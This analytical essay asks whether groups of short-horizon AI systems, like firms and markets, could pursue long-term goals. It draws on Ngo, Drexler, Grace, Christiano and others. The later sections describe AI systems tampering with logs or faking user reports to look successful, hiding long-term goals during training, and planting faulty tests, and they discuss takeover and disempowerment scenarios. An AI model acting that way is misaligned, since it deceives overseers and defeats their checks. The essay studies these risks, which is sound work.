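# Corporations and markets as analogies for groups of AI systems that pursue long-term goals

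## What it means to call a firm, or a group of AI systems, an agent

Companies, bureaucracies and markets often produce results years beyond anything their members plan for or care about. People who study AI risk use this fact to ask whether many AI systems could together pursue a distant goal even if none of them cares about anything beyond its current task. One common hope is that systems with only near-term goals have little reason to gather power or resist being switched off. If this isn't true of groups, testing the systems one at a time may not reveal it.

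A *short-horizon system* has goals that concern only outcomes that arrive soon, such as finishing its current task, though it may have detailed information about the distant future. A *composed system*, such as a firm, a market or a team of AI agents, consists of many parts that act separately. "AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents" (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *AI organization* for a team of AI agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal. *Long-horizon optimization* means steering events toward an outcome years away by adjusting present choices.

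People easily confuse a long task, a long-term plan and a long-term goal. A long task takes a long time. A program that translates a million archived letters may run for a year, but it only needs to deal with one letter at a time. A long-term plan describes steps far into the future, but its writer need not want it to succeed. A consultant can write a thirty-year railway plan without caring whether the railway is ever built. A system has a long-term goal only if some outcome years away affects what it does now, so that it would act differently today if that served the outcome better. AI systems can work through long tasks and write long-term plans without having any such goal.

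### Corporations as artificial agents

People now use corporations to think about AI systems, but an early version of the comparison used ideas about artificial agents to describe corporations. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, but argued that people already share the planet with artificial agents, namely corporations. A corporation owns property, signs contracts, has goals and makes plans to reach them, so it fits a standard textbook definition of an agent, which is anything one can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it.

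Kuipers thinks that whether a corporation is an agent separate from the people who run it depends on its size. A tiny company's agency is indistinguishable from that of its founders, while a large company's is distinct from that of even its most powerful member. Kuipers's evidence is that Apple was able to fire Steve Jobs in 1985. Kuipers also says that corporations have no consciousness, and therefore no conscience, and no imagination except what their members supply.

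The textbook definition of an agent is broad enough to include a thermostat, so meeting it does not show that a firm pursues distant goals. The definition also does not measure how capable a group is. For that, people usually turn to the idea of a "collective superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* defines this as a system of many smaller intellects that, as a whole, far outperforms any mind or group existing today across a wide range of very general fields. Existing firms do not meet this definition. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, describes them as strong wherever a job splits into human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have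 discovered general relativity.

Some people now use the comparison as a warning, and others find it reassuring. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper from Google, raises the possibility that AI systems which each fall short of general intelligence could form "group agents", much as humans do in corporations, and so do things no single member could. A group has *group agency* when it acts as one agent with goals of its own. On the reassuring side, Katja Grace argues that people already live alongside powerful, goal-seeking and imperfectly aligned entities, namely corporations.

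### Six traits and one ordinary firm

Both camps call firms *goal-directed*, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. In the loose sense, a system is goal-directed if it reliably brings about some outcome, regardless of how it works internally. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objects that one can describe practically any behaviour as maximising something, so the description predicts very little. Ngo argues that one has to look at how the system decides, and proposes six traits to look for: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Each is a matter of degree, and Ngo does not claim that the list is complete.

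An imaginary company that makes water pumps has four hundred employees, a board, and a plan for a second factory that will take twelve years to pay for itself.

Self-awareness, in Ngo's sense, means understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it. The pump company has this understanding. Its accountants know what it owns, its lawyers know who could sue it, and its sales staff know how customers will take a price rise. Nearly all of this understanding is in people's heads. Kuipers likewise says that corporate knowledge in general is held partly in databases and memos but mostly in members' minds and skills. Planning, which means considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones, also comes from people. Managers compare three sites for the factory, and the company has no planning ability apart from theirs.

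Consequentialism here means choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes, not the moral theory of that name. A company may be more consequentialist in this sense than the people who work there. A purchasing clerk who is indifferent to profit can still apply a rule that every new machine must earn back its price in five years, and so make the choice that favours profit. Somebody had to write the rule, but it still works after that person leaves.

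Scale is sensitivity to effects over large distances and long periods. In a reply to a reader, Ngo requires only that differences in expected long-term outcomes should *sometimes* change current choices. The pump company meets this standard, since a forecast that demand will collapse in ten years would stop construction now. Yet the manager in charge of the factory may retire in four years. Part of the company's sensitivity comes from that manager's training and pride in the work, and part comes from owners and lenders, who respond to distant payoffs because current prices reflect them.

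The company does worst on *coherence*, the degree to which a system's parts work toward the same goal. The sales department wants twenty pump models, while production wants three. Two regional directors would each rather have the factory cancelled than let the other get it.

A firm's flexibility, its ability to adapt a plan as circumstances change, varies with the situation. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can react as fast as any individual would, but the organisation does no new thinking in that moment. Its contribution is the procedures and incentives that people may have worked out over months or years. The pump company can likewise respond quickly when someone has already written the procedure, but it is slow when the whole firm has to reconsider.

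A firm has several of these traits largely because it employs people who have them, which limits what we can learn about AI from firms. A firm staffed entirely by short-horizon AI systems could still get planning and self-awareness from its members, because a system can reason well about the year 2040 without caring what happens then. Kuipers pictured something close to such a firm in 2012, a corporation with no human workers or even shareholders. The firm could not get scale from its members in the same way. If its choices responded to distant outcomes, the cause would have to be something other than a member who cares about them, such as a rule, an owner or a market.

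### How the members shape the whole

Ngo thinks a group can be goal-directed, because he sees no reason why a single neural network must have all six traits. How goal-directed the group is depends on how its members came to work together. If developers train them mainly to cooperate, the group is more likely to be goal-directed as a whole, even when no single member is very agentic. But Ngo expects training to involve some competition too, which undermines coherence and may also teach each member to seek influence in the short term to beat the others. Members that never met in training would have to rely on whatever general skill at cooperation they have.

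Copies of one agent should understand each other well and largely share goals, so an observer might learn most of what there is to know about the group by studying the original. A group of specialists is harder to understand. For example, one member might forecast, another draft plans and another carry them out, and together they can be much more agentic than any of them alone. Ngo sees an advantage in this specialisation, since people might safely use some of the specialists without the rest.

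In a 2022 AXRP interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo said that if one system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, many copies of it will be aligned too. He thought researchers should solve the single-agent case before relying on "messy multi-agent dynamics". His inference from one system to many now looks less secure, as Shen and colleagues warn that agents individually trained to be aligned can still act in misaligned ways as a group.

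Ngo's most striking example of a group effect is humanity. Humans took over the world across millennia without a unified plan, and nobody had to strategise over centuries. It was enough for many individuals to extend their own influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield.

Is that long-horizon optimization, or only a very large cumulative effect? From a distance it resembles steering. Block one valley and people spread through the next, so the expansion seems to find its way around obstacles. But each detour also paid off for the people who made it, and for that reason the detours cannot settle the question. The telling case would be one where the two interests came apart, say a continent that humans could reach only if three generations accepted heavy losses first. A system steering toward world dominance would pay that price. People pursuing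 influence within their own lifetimes mostly would not, and nothing in Ngo's account would make them. By the definition used here, then, the expansion was a cumulative effect. It was goal-directed at most in the loose sense of reliably producing an outcome. (There are exceptions at the edges. Ngo notes that some people do aim at effects centuries away.)

Ngo distinguishes three ways AI systems might come to hold power: they seek it as an *instrumental goal*, because it helps with other goals; they want it for its own sake; or they acquire it without aiming at it. Individual humans sought power in the first two ways on a small scale, but the species as a whole acquired it without aiming at it, and other animals still lost their habitats. A group of AI systems could likewise displace people without having a long-term goal, in which case a search for such a goal would find nothing.

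### A collection of services, or one agent

Whether advanced AI will be a group at all is a separate dispute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that general AI would arrive as a growing collection of services. Each would perform a bounded task with bounded resources, and some would develop new services. His standard example is a translation system that might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry but have no goals beyond translating the text.

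Drexler argues in much of the report that a system of rational agents need not itself behave like one rational agent. The opposite assumption relies on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Drexler says the theorem covers individuals and does not carry over to groups. In a textbook voting example, one agent ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but by majority vote the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no utility function can score the options that way. Drexler adds that AI services can compete or criticise one another's proposals, and that a user can consult one and ignore its rival, which makes no sense with a single agent.

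This shows that a collection of services need not be an agent, but not that it won't become one. Drexler acknowledges that societies and organisations may be drawn toward instrumental goals such as acquiring resources, and he calls for more study of the conditions under which coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

Ngo replied the same month in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), agreeing that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. But Ngo objected that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are hard to divide among services. To write the reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind and revise it throughout, and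 it is unclear how separate services would share that work. It would also be more efficient to merge services that need similar abilities.

Ngo argued that a company has no reason to keep its chief executive once the executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it. The narrow systems would then consolidate into one that makes decisions and acts, and someone may well give it an open-ended goal like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

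The main disagreement is about the overseer, the part of the system that coordinates the rest. An overseer that combines services for arbitrary new tasks needs a broad understanding of the world. Ngo suspects that it also needs arbitrarily long episodes, because it has to carry out complex plans and monitor them. If so, a system built from short-horizon services would still have a long-horizon part. Ngo guesses that Drexler would respond by building the overseer from bounded services too. How well such an overseer would perform compared with a unified one is an empirical question.

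Later developments partly support both Drexler and Ngo. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler judged that the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although large language models were unlike anything his earlier report had anticipated. That seems fair for bounded tasks. But the separate "services" in a team of AI agents are now often one general model given different instructions, which is closer to the merging of abilities that Ngo expected.

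Ngo's view has since changed, mostly on coherence. In 2020, Ngo thought competition between members counted against a group being an agent. *Coalitional agency* (2024) treats an agent as a coalition of parts that have their own interests and bargain with each other, and says that companies and even countries can be agents in this way. Its example is the United States, which formed as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since. In 2025, after leaving OpenAI, Ngo began looking for a theory of agency that would extend this idea to every scale, from the parts of one mind to whole civilisations. Ngo calls the idea speculative, and *Coalitional agency* does not return to the argument with Drexler.

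If that is right, the pump company can be an agent even though its directors feud, provided that they strike bargains and keep them. Their feuding may still make it a bad agent. Ngo concedes that letting every part of an organisation weigh in on every decision can cause what the economist Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which the boundaries between the parts break down and the organisation becomes steadily more dysfunctional.

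## How a firm or market can look further ahead than its members

A group can act on a distant outcome in two main ways, even when most of its members care only about the near future. If owners can sell a project before it pays off, they have a reason to consider the distant payoff now, because the sale price depends on what buyers expect it to be. Alternatively, a few people can hold a long-term goal and give everyone else short tasks that serve it.

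### Selling on before the payoff

Suppose a project pays 100 after three years and nothing before that. Each owner holds it for one year and wants a 5% return. The last owner will collect 100, and so will pay 100 ÷ 1.05 = 95.24 for it at the end of year two. The previous owner expects to sell at 95.24, and so will pay 95.24 ÷ 1.05 = 90.70 at the end of year one. That makes the project worth 90.70 ÷ 1.05 = 86.38 today. If it costs 80 to build, someone who plans to sell it after a year will build it.

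The decision to build depends on what happens in year three. If the final payoff dropped to 90, the project would be worth only 77.75 now and the first owner would not build it. This is long-horizon optimization, even though no owner cares about anything more than a year away. A resale price lets each owner profit from payoffs that come after they sell, whereas people in Ngo's example of humanity's expansion had no way to profit in the present from a benefit that would reach their great-grandchildren.

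This chain of sales can fail because each owner has to predict what the next buyer will pay. Suppose next year's buyer can't judge the project and offers only 80. Then the project is worth 80 ÷ 1.05 = 76.19 today, which is less than it costs. Nobody builds it, even though it would have paid 100 and the buyer after next might have judged it well.

Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding it, commonly uses the same one-step calculation to value distant rewards. The system estimates the value of its present situation as the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the next situation's value (V(now) = reward + γ × V(next)). If γ, the discount factor, is 1 ÷ 1.05 and the only reward is the 100 at the end, the answer is again 86.38. Each update looks just one step ahead, and a bad estimate at any step does the same damage as a bad buyer in the market. But one system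 holds all these estimates, whereas in a market they are spread over people who may never meet.

### Whether real firms break the chain

Many managers say they would give up long-term value to improve the next earnings report. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. They found that 78% of those surveyed would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. According to a news report on the survey, *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions*, more than half would delay a project they knew was profitable to meet an earnings target, and about 80% would cut research, advertising or maintenance in ways that could hurt the company later. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the severe market reaction when a company misses its target.

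The strongest evidence on the other side comes from what firms do. In *Do IPO Firms Become Myopic?*, Maksimovic, Phillips and Yang (2023) matched US companies that went public with similar companies that stayed private, using 5,952,500 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). In the five years after listing, the public companies grew faster and responded more strongly to growth opportunities. Their lead then faded but did not reverse. The researchers found no under-investment relative to private firms, even among those they considered most at risk.

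Both findings can be true. The survey asked what executives would be willing to do, so it doesn't measure how much value they destroy. The comparison with private firms shows that a stock market doesn't make companies more short-sighted, but private owners may be short-sighted too.

Some of this argument concerns quarterly reports, which may not be the problem. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a letter, opposes a US proposal to let companies report twice a year instead of four times. It cites a study finding that after Britain dropped its quarterly requirement in 2014, companies that stopped reporting quarterly did not invest significantly more for the long term. (Rajgopal, who worked on the survey, was also one of that study's researchers.) The letter also notes that US companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure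 while reporting every quarter. That spending shows that investors will sometimes pay now for distant returns, though not that they have judged the returns correctly.

The resale example suggests that it matters how well buyers can see ahead, and Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2022) tested a close version of this idea. Using hand-collected data from regulatory filings on the time horizons of firms' investments, they found that firms with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term forecasts were more informative. The effect was larger where managers had stronger incentives to raise the current share price. So a manager who cares only about today's price may still invest for the long term if the people buying the shares can judge long-term prospects.

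Buyers probably find breakthrough research the hardest thing to judge, so one would expect it to suffer first. INFORMS's *Are Quarterly Earnings Pressures Hurting Companies' Long-Term Innovation Prospects?* (2026) describes a study with a similar result, in which US public companies under more short-term financial pressure produced fewer influential and novel innovations. Firms may also pick projects to suit their buyers. In the model behind *The short-termism trap* (2024), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, firms compete for well-informed investors with short horizons, and this competition can cancel all the benefits of an informative share price. Long-term investors help only if there are enough of them.

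On balance, resale lets firms act on outcomes beyond their owners' horizons, though it works best for payoffs that a stranger can check. A market of AI traders that each close their positions within the day could, in principle, respond to payoffs decades away in the same way.

### Long-term goals at the top

In a hierarchy, somebody holds the long-term goal. Suppose a pump company's board wants a factory that will take twelve years to pay for itself. An engineer designs one valve, a lawyer checks one contract, and each finishes within weeks. Their managers can judge the valve and the contract without waiting to see how the factory does. The company needs only a few people who care about the twelve-year result, plus some way of dividing the work so that doing each task well produces the factory the board wants.

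In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman base an optimistic argument on this arrangement. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields and, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI that pursues long-term strategies. But they think such an AI would face humans assisted by short-horizon AI systems, not the unaided humans people usually imagine. Their thought experiment pits a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisors against a firm run entirely by AI. For people to lose control, they argue, the all-AI firm would need a large advantage, which would have to come from better long-term strategy because both firms have excellent engineers.

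Barak and Edelman doubt that this advantage exists, because they expect intelligence to bring diminishing returns at long horizons. They compare this to weather forecasting, where an elaborate computer simulation easily beats a rule of thumb for the next few days, but its lead shrinks as the date gets further off, until both do about equally well. They expect company strategy to behave similarly, because it depends on many people who are hard to predict.

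Barak and Edelman also distinguish an "AI advisor" from an "AI CEO". An advisor might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which a board can understand and check. An AI CEO would follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen based on millions of possible continuations. The board would have to trust it blindly for years, which they think a sensible board wouldn't do.

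The data come from cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering military service, scored from 1 to 9. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors averaged 7.4, about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, but earned 640,000 kronor a year, while the executives earned 1,926,000. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

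The argument from executives' scores is the weakest part of the essay. The scores rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 in medium-sized firms and 6.7 in the largest, as one would expect if the ability helped. Boards also want experience, stamina and a talent for handling people, and selecting for several traits at once yields less of each than selecting for that trait alone. The scores describe differences among people, so they are weak evidence about a system well outside the human range.

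The weather comparison has a problem too. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that weather settles around an average, while wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time. One of the two replied that a simple rule describes the growth and the rest is noise. But a planner may not need to predict the noise. The pump company can't know the demand for pumps in 2045, but it can keep its debts low and buy spare land. An AI that was better at building such reserves would gain an advantage over decades without forecasting particular events.

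By 2026 AI agents had become very good at tasks that people can check quickly, such as writing code, much as Barak and Edelman expected. One premise of their essay was that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. That was true in 2022, but developers now routinely use it to train agents. Neither development shows how well an AI would run a company for ten years.

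### How short tasks could produce long-term goals

The hierarchy is reassuring only if the AI workers have short horizons. Barak and Edelman think training on short tasks will mostly ensure this. They imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could plant a faulty test, accept a low score now, and get high scores later. They argue that it wouldn't, because its training rewards each task separately rather than rewarding the total score.

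The paper also gives a real example. The language model GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word of human text. After enough repetitions of "blah", the next "blah" is easy to predict, so a model that maximised its total score over a long passage might make a few bad predictions in order to start repeating "blah" forever. GPT-3 does not do this. But the paper concedes in a footnote that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals for subtle reasons.

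Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments. He agreed that short, well-defined tasks would probably be AI's strength, and that deliberately sticking to them could significantly delay the most serious dangers. But he thought Barak and Edelman had considered only one reason why AI systems with long-term goals might win out, which was that people want good long-term planners, and he described two more.

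One example is a company that wants better code. It can have people read the code and the AI's explanation of it, or run the code and look at the results, such as what users say in the first hour. Judging by results usually works better, especially once the AI writes code that people struggle to assess. But it also rewards any AI that makes the results look good by other means, such as altering logs or faking user reports. Similarly, the surveyed executives admitted they would cut maintenance to meet an earnings target.

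Suppose the company discovers the tampering months later, when customers fail to return. The obvious remedy is to train the AI on these cases as examples of what not to do. The AI might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that people would later catch, which requires it to care about what people will find out in the future. In that case, the company has trained a programmer that looks months ahead when it wanted one that looks an hour ahead. Christiano adds that this can happen even without training on the late discoveries. If 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and the other 95% keep taking short-term chances to cheat, people will discard the cheats and keep the 5%. His "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers went on using roughly the methods of 2022.

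The other route is deception. If an AI happened to acquire a long-term goal during training, almost any such goal would give it a reason to score well on its short tasks, because a low score might lead the training process to change the goal. Training on short tasks could therefore favour a system with a hidden long-term goal as readily as one that only wants a good score. Christiano called this speculative but plausible, and estimated perhaps a 25% chance that it would soon become a serious problem and resist simple fixes.

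Edelman answered that the essay's main claim would fail only if AI systems were extremely consistent in deceiving people, since otherwise people could use the systems that weren't deceptive. Christiano agreed that inconsistency would help a great deal, but said that people might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive, and might choose those because they worked better. That seems right, and it weakens the hierarchy in particular, because a chief executive who can't check the workers' results no longer knows which goals the firm is serving.

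### Drift without a planner

Christiano had already described a failure on the scale of a whole economy in *What failure looks like* (2019), and much of it requires no AI system with a plan. AI makes it far easier to achieve whatever people can measure quickly. Reducing the number of *reported* crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier than helping them work out what is true. A company that pursues profit with ever better tools will at first mostly serve its customers, but Christiano suggests that it will eventually do better by manipulating them and capturing its regulators. Each step looks like success on the chosen measure. People gradually lose the ability to correct course, because the information and advice they would need come from the same process.

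*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument. Economies and states have served people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, that dependence fades. The paper compares this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. For example, companies with few employees can use their profits to lobby for laws that make it easier to replace the remaining ones.

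The drift as a whole is a cumulative effect, like humanity's expansion, but the economy may still contain much long-horizon optimization. In a chain of resale, each owner has a reason to provide what the final buyer will pay for. If people account for a shrinking share of spending, markets will still reward careful preparation for the distant future, but less and less of that preparation will be for people.

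In the comments on the 2022 essay, another reader compared misaligned AI to climate change, and Edelman's reply is also an objection here. A business that uses a misaligned AI, like one that employs a dishonest accountant, bears much of the damage itself, and real companies spend heavily to avoid such damage. Climate change is harder to deal with because the harm from emissions falls almost entirely on others. This is a good answer where AI systems cheat the firm that uses them, but it is weaker against *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the AI may do exactly what its owner wants. If the pump company replaces its four hundred employees, it keeps the savings, while any loss of workers' political influence affects the whole country. Edelman accepted that the case for worrying would be convincing if the harm from misalignment fell almost entirely on others.

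## Grace's argument from corporations, and where critics say the analogy breaks

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts uses corporations to test the standard argument that AI is an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Corporations are powerful, sometimes pursue goals that harm people, and can act for payoffs years away, yet they have not destroyed humanity.

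Grace divides the standard argument into three premises. The first is that superhuman AI systems, meaning those somewhat more capable than the most capable person, will probably be goal-directed. Customers will pay for systems that pursue goals, training may produce such systems by accident, and a system with conflicting preferences has some reason to make them more consistent.

The second premise is that the outcomes these systems pursue will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify a goal that captures human welfare, or how to make sure that training instils the goal the developers chose. An AI with a disastrous goal can also be useful for years. For example, an AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harmed everyone else.

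According to the third premise, AI systems with bad goals would take control of the future. They might do it quickly, by inventing powerful technology or improving themselves, or slowly, by gathering money and influence faster than people can.

Grace then replaces "superhuman AI" with "corporation". Investors want firms that pursue goals, and as with AI, nobody knows how to give a firm a goal that matches human welfare. Firms can do far more than any individual, and they accumulate resources. A couple of details don't carry over, since nobody creates a firm by machine learning, but Grace thinks the argument survives without them. The argument then implies that corporations will very likely ruin the future, which hardly anyone believes.

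So the standard argument must leave something out. Grace suggests three possibilities: corporations consist of people, who can rein them in somewhat; corporations are not smart enough; or corporations are not coherent enough. Any of these might be the right explanation, but then the argument about AI has to include it and show that AI systems will be different.

Someone may still fill the gap Grace finds in the argument, and Grace doesn't claim otherwise. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but can't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. The fact that corporations haven't destroyed humanity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if they had, nobody would be alive to observe it.

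Grace writes most about how coherently a system pursues its goals. A thermostat pushes a room toward 68 degrees Fahrenheit and does nothing else. A perfect maximiser of the same goal would also upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire if that made 68 degrees slightly more certain. Firms and people fall between the two, and Grace thinks buyers may want AI systems that do too, because employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. An AI system might therefore act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without any drive to take over the world for Walmart's sake.

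### Short-term goals

Grace also argues that seizing power takes a while, so it makes sense only for a system that cares enough about what happens afterwards. For example, someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't use the time to raise money to invest in better chess. People often have goals for years ahead but rarely for a hundred years ahead, so there may be little commercial reason to build AI systems with very long-term goals. Grace leaves open whether training on short-term goals might produce long-term ones anyway.

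In the argument about corporations, Grace treats each firm as one goal-directed thing and makes no claim about how far ahead its members look. None of Grace's three possible explanations mentions short horizons. Grace does not make the further argument that society can live with firms, whose members mostly think about the near future, and so could perhaps live with a firm of short-horizon AI systems too.

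The inference is also weak. Many firms have founders, owners or directors who care about distant results, so their record is little evidence about groups in which nobody does. And if a firm plans further ahead than its members, as resale allows, then the members' short horizons have not shortened the firm's, and something else must be keeping the firm tolerable. If the people who work there are what keeps it tolerable, a firm of AI systems would lack that safeguard. Grace's point about short-term goals is therefore stronger for a single system than for a group.

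Critics dispute this argument even for a single AI system. They say that people do have goals that extend more than a century ahead and would build AI to pursue them, and that goals spanning only a few years may already be dangerous. If an AI system could take over the world within a year, doing so might be the most natural way to reach a goal due in three years.

Whether a system has reason to attempt a takeover therefore depends partly on how its horizon compares with the time the takeover would need. A system that cares only about the next hour has no reason to start a takeover that lasts a year, but one that manages a three-year construction project might. Grace also remarks that ruling the universe would help a little with finding romance, but it is so hard and expensive that nobody looking for a partner considers it. The critics' reply works only if a takeover would be easy and inexpensive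 for AI as well as quick, and neither side has a good estimate of the effort or expense.

### Scale, and the record of governments

The same critics say that corporations differ from AI because they have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each employs relatively few people, who coordinate poorly and only partly share its aims. AI systems could grow far more capable. The critics expect developers to keep improving them because some goals, such as preventing all disease, are very hard, and competition makes others harder. For example, an election campaign whose opponent has a powerful AI would need a more powerful one to win. The critics therefore think it matters little whether the first superhuman system, which would be only somewhat better than the best person, could take over.

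Corporations don't overpower everyone else partly because they compete with each other and their members want different things. The small size of each firm can't be the whole explanation, because Grace's argument concerns a set of corporations that together employ a great many people. So the critics' reply depends heavily on AI systems coordinating better than firms do.

Grace agrees that scale matters. AI systems with slightly more combined capability than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while the equivalent of a million human civilisations probably could. But Grace warns against confusing what one clever mind can do with what a society can do. Even with von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years.

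Another objection is that Grace should have looked at governments, which are the most powerful human organisations and have a worse record than corporations. They have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on their people. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems able to last forever.

This objection also makes the good record of firms weaker evidence that they are harmless. Governments would not let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, and they might limit any company that threatened to become a rival. Firms may look harmless partly because more powerful governments restrain them. AI systems more powerful than any government would have no such restraint, so anyone reassured by the comparison with firms needs to explain what would replace it.

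### Would the differences hold for a firm of AI copies?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, lists more differences in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He compares corporations with a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. A firm staffed by copies of one AI model is a less extreme case than a paperclip maximiser, and only some of the limits on human firms would apply to it.

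One limit is that firms excel only at work they can split up. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against "the World", a large number of people who chose their moves together. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often worse at it than their chief executives.

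A simple calculation shows why extra people help so little. Suppose everyone at the pump company proposes a strategy, and the quality of the proposals follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten proposals will average about 115, the best of a hundred about 125, and the best of a thousand about 132. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the last, and the company benefits only if someone can recognise the best proposal. AI copies would face the same problem, perhaps more severely, since copies of one model may propose similar things. But their developers could raise the average by replacing the model with a more capable one, while a company can't upgrade its employees' brains.

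Hiring also doesn't make anyone think faster. A thousand employees can read a thousand contracts at once, but when each step of a task depends on the one before, the work goes no faster than people can think. This limit would not hold for AI copies, which could run on faster hardware. They would still have to wait for processes in the outside world, such as concrete setting in a new factory.

Communication takes effort for people because they have to put their thoughts into words. A superintelligence could avoid this by working as one very large mind, or as copies that cooperate perfectly. The members of current AI organizations, such as those that Shen and colleagues studied, are more like employees in this respect, and being copies doesn't guarantee perfect cooperation.

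Human members might also refuse to help cause a catastrophe. Tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically toward the outside world, as Yudkowsky puts it, but even their staff might refuse to be turned into paperclips. AI copies would refuse only if their training had disposed them to, and they might all decide the same way. Suppose a plan needs the help of twenty people, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty go along is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If twenty copies always make the same choice, the chance is 80%. Real employees influence each other, so the actual difference is smaller, but a firm of copies could still lose most of this protection.

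The law restrains companies partly by threatening individuals. A company might gain from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who arranged it would risk prison for only part of the benefit. Nobody can imprison an AI copy, though the threat would still work on an AI-run firm's human owners and directors, if it had any and they knew what it was doing.

Finally, a company faces other companies, governments, customers and suppliers, all made up of people who think about as fast and as well as its own staff. A firm of AI copies would face similar opposition if its rivals had similar AI, which is roughly the world that Barak and Edelman expect. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, add that people could keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users, as they do with companies. Yudkowsky worries that a project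 two months ahead could turn that lead into an overwhelming one once its AI began improving itself at machine speed. Rivals might also fail to restrain each other if they all relied on copies of the same model.

### Are smarter systems less coherent?

If firms are tolerable because they are incoherent, it matters whether advanced AI will be too. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google Brain, proposed that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent, and tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists.

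Four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, which gave 60 entries. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, then ranked every entry by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody knew the hypothesis, and each ranker started from a randomly ordered list. Within each category, including institutions, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence.

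Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and it is weak evidence. The scientists had similar backgrounds and knew him personally. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. They may have judged clever creatures incoherent because their aims are harder to follow. For example, a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people don't understand.

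The survey question also combined how well a single fixed goal explains something's behaviour with how far that thing avoids undermining itself. Commenters on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a critique of the later work, pointed out that something can have one of these properties without the other. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google does, but a company can pursue many complicated goals without its departments getting in each other's way.

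An incoherent system can still be harmful. Sohl-Dickstein notes that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. A system with an ability of 100 that uses only 30% of it coherently is therefore more effective than one with an ability of 10 that uses 80%, by a score of 30 to 8. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly objects that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence.

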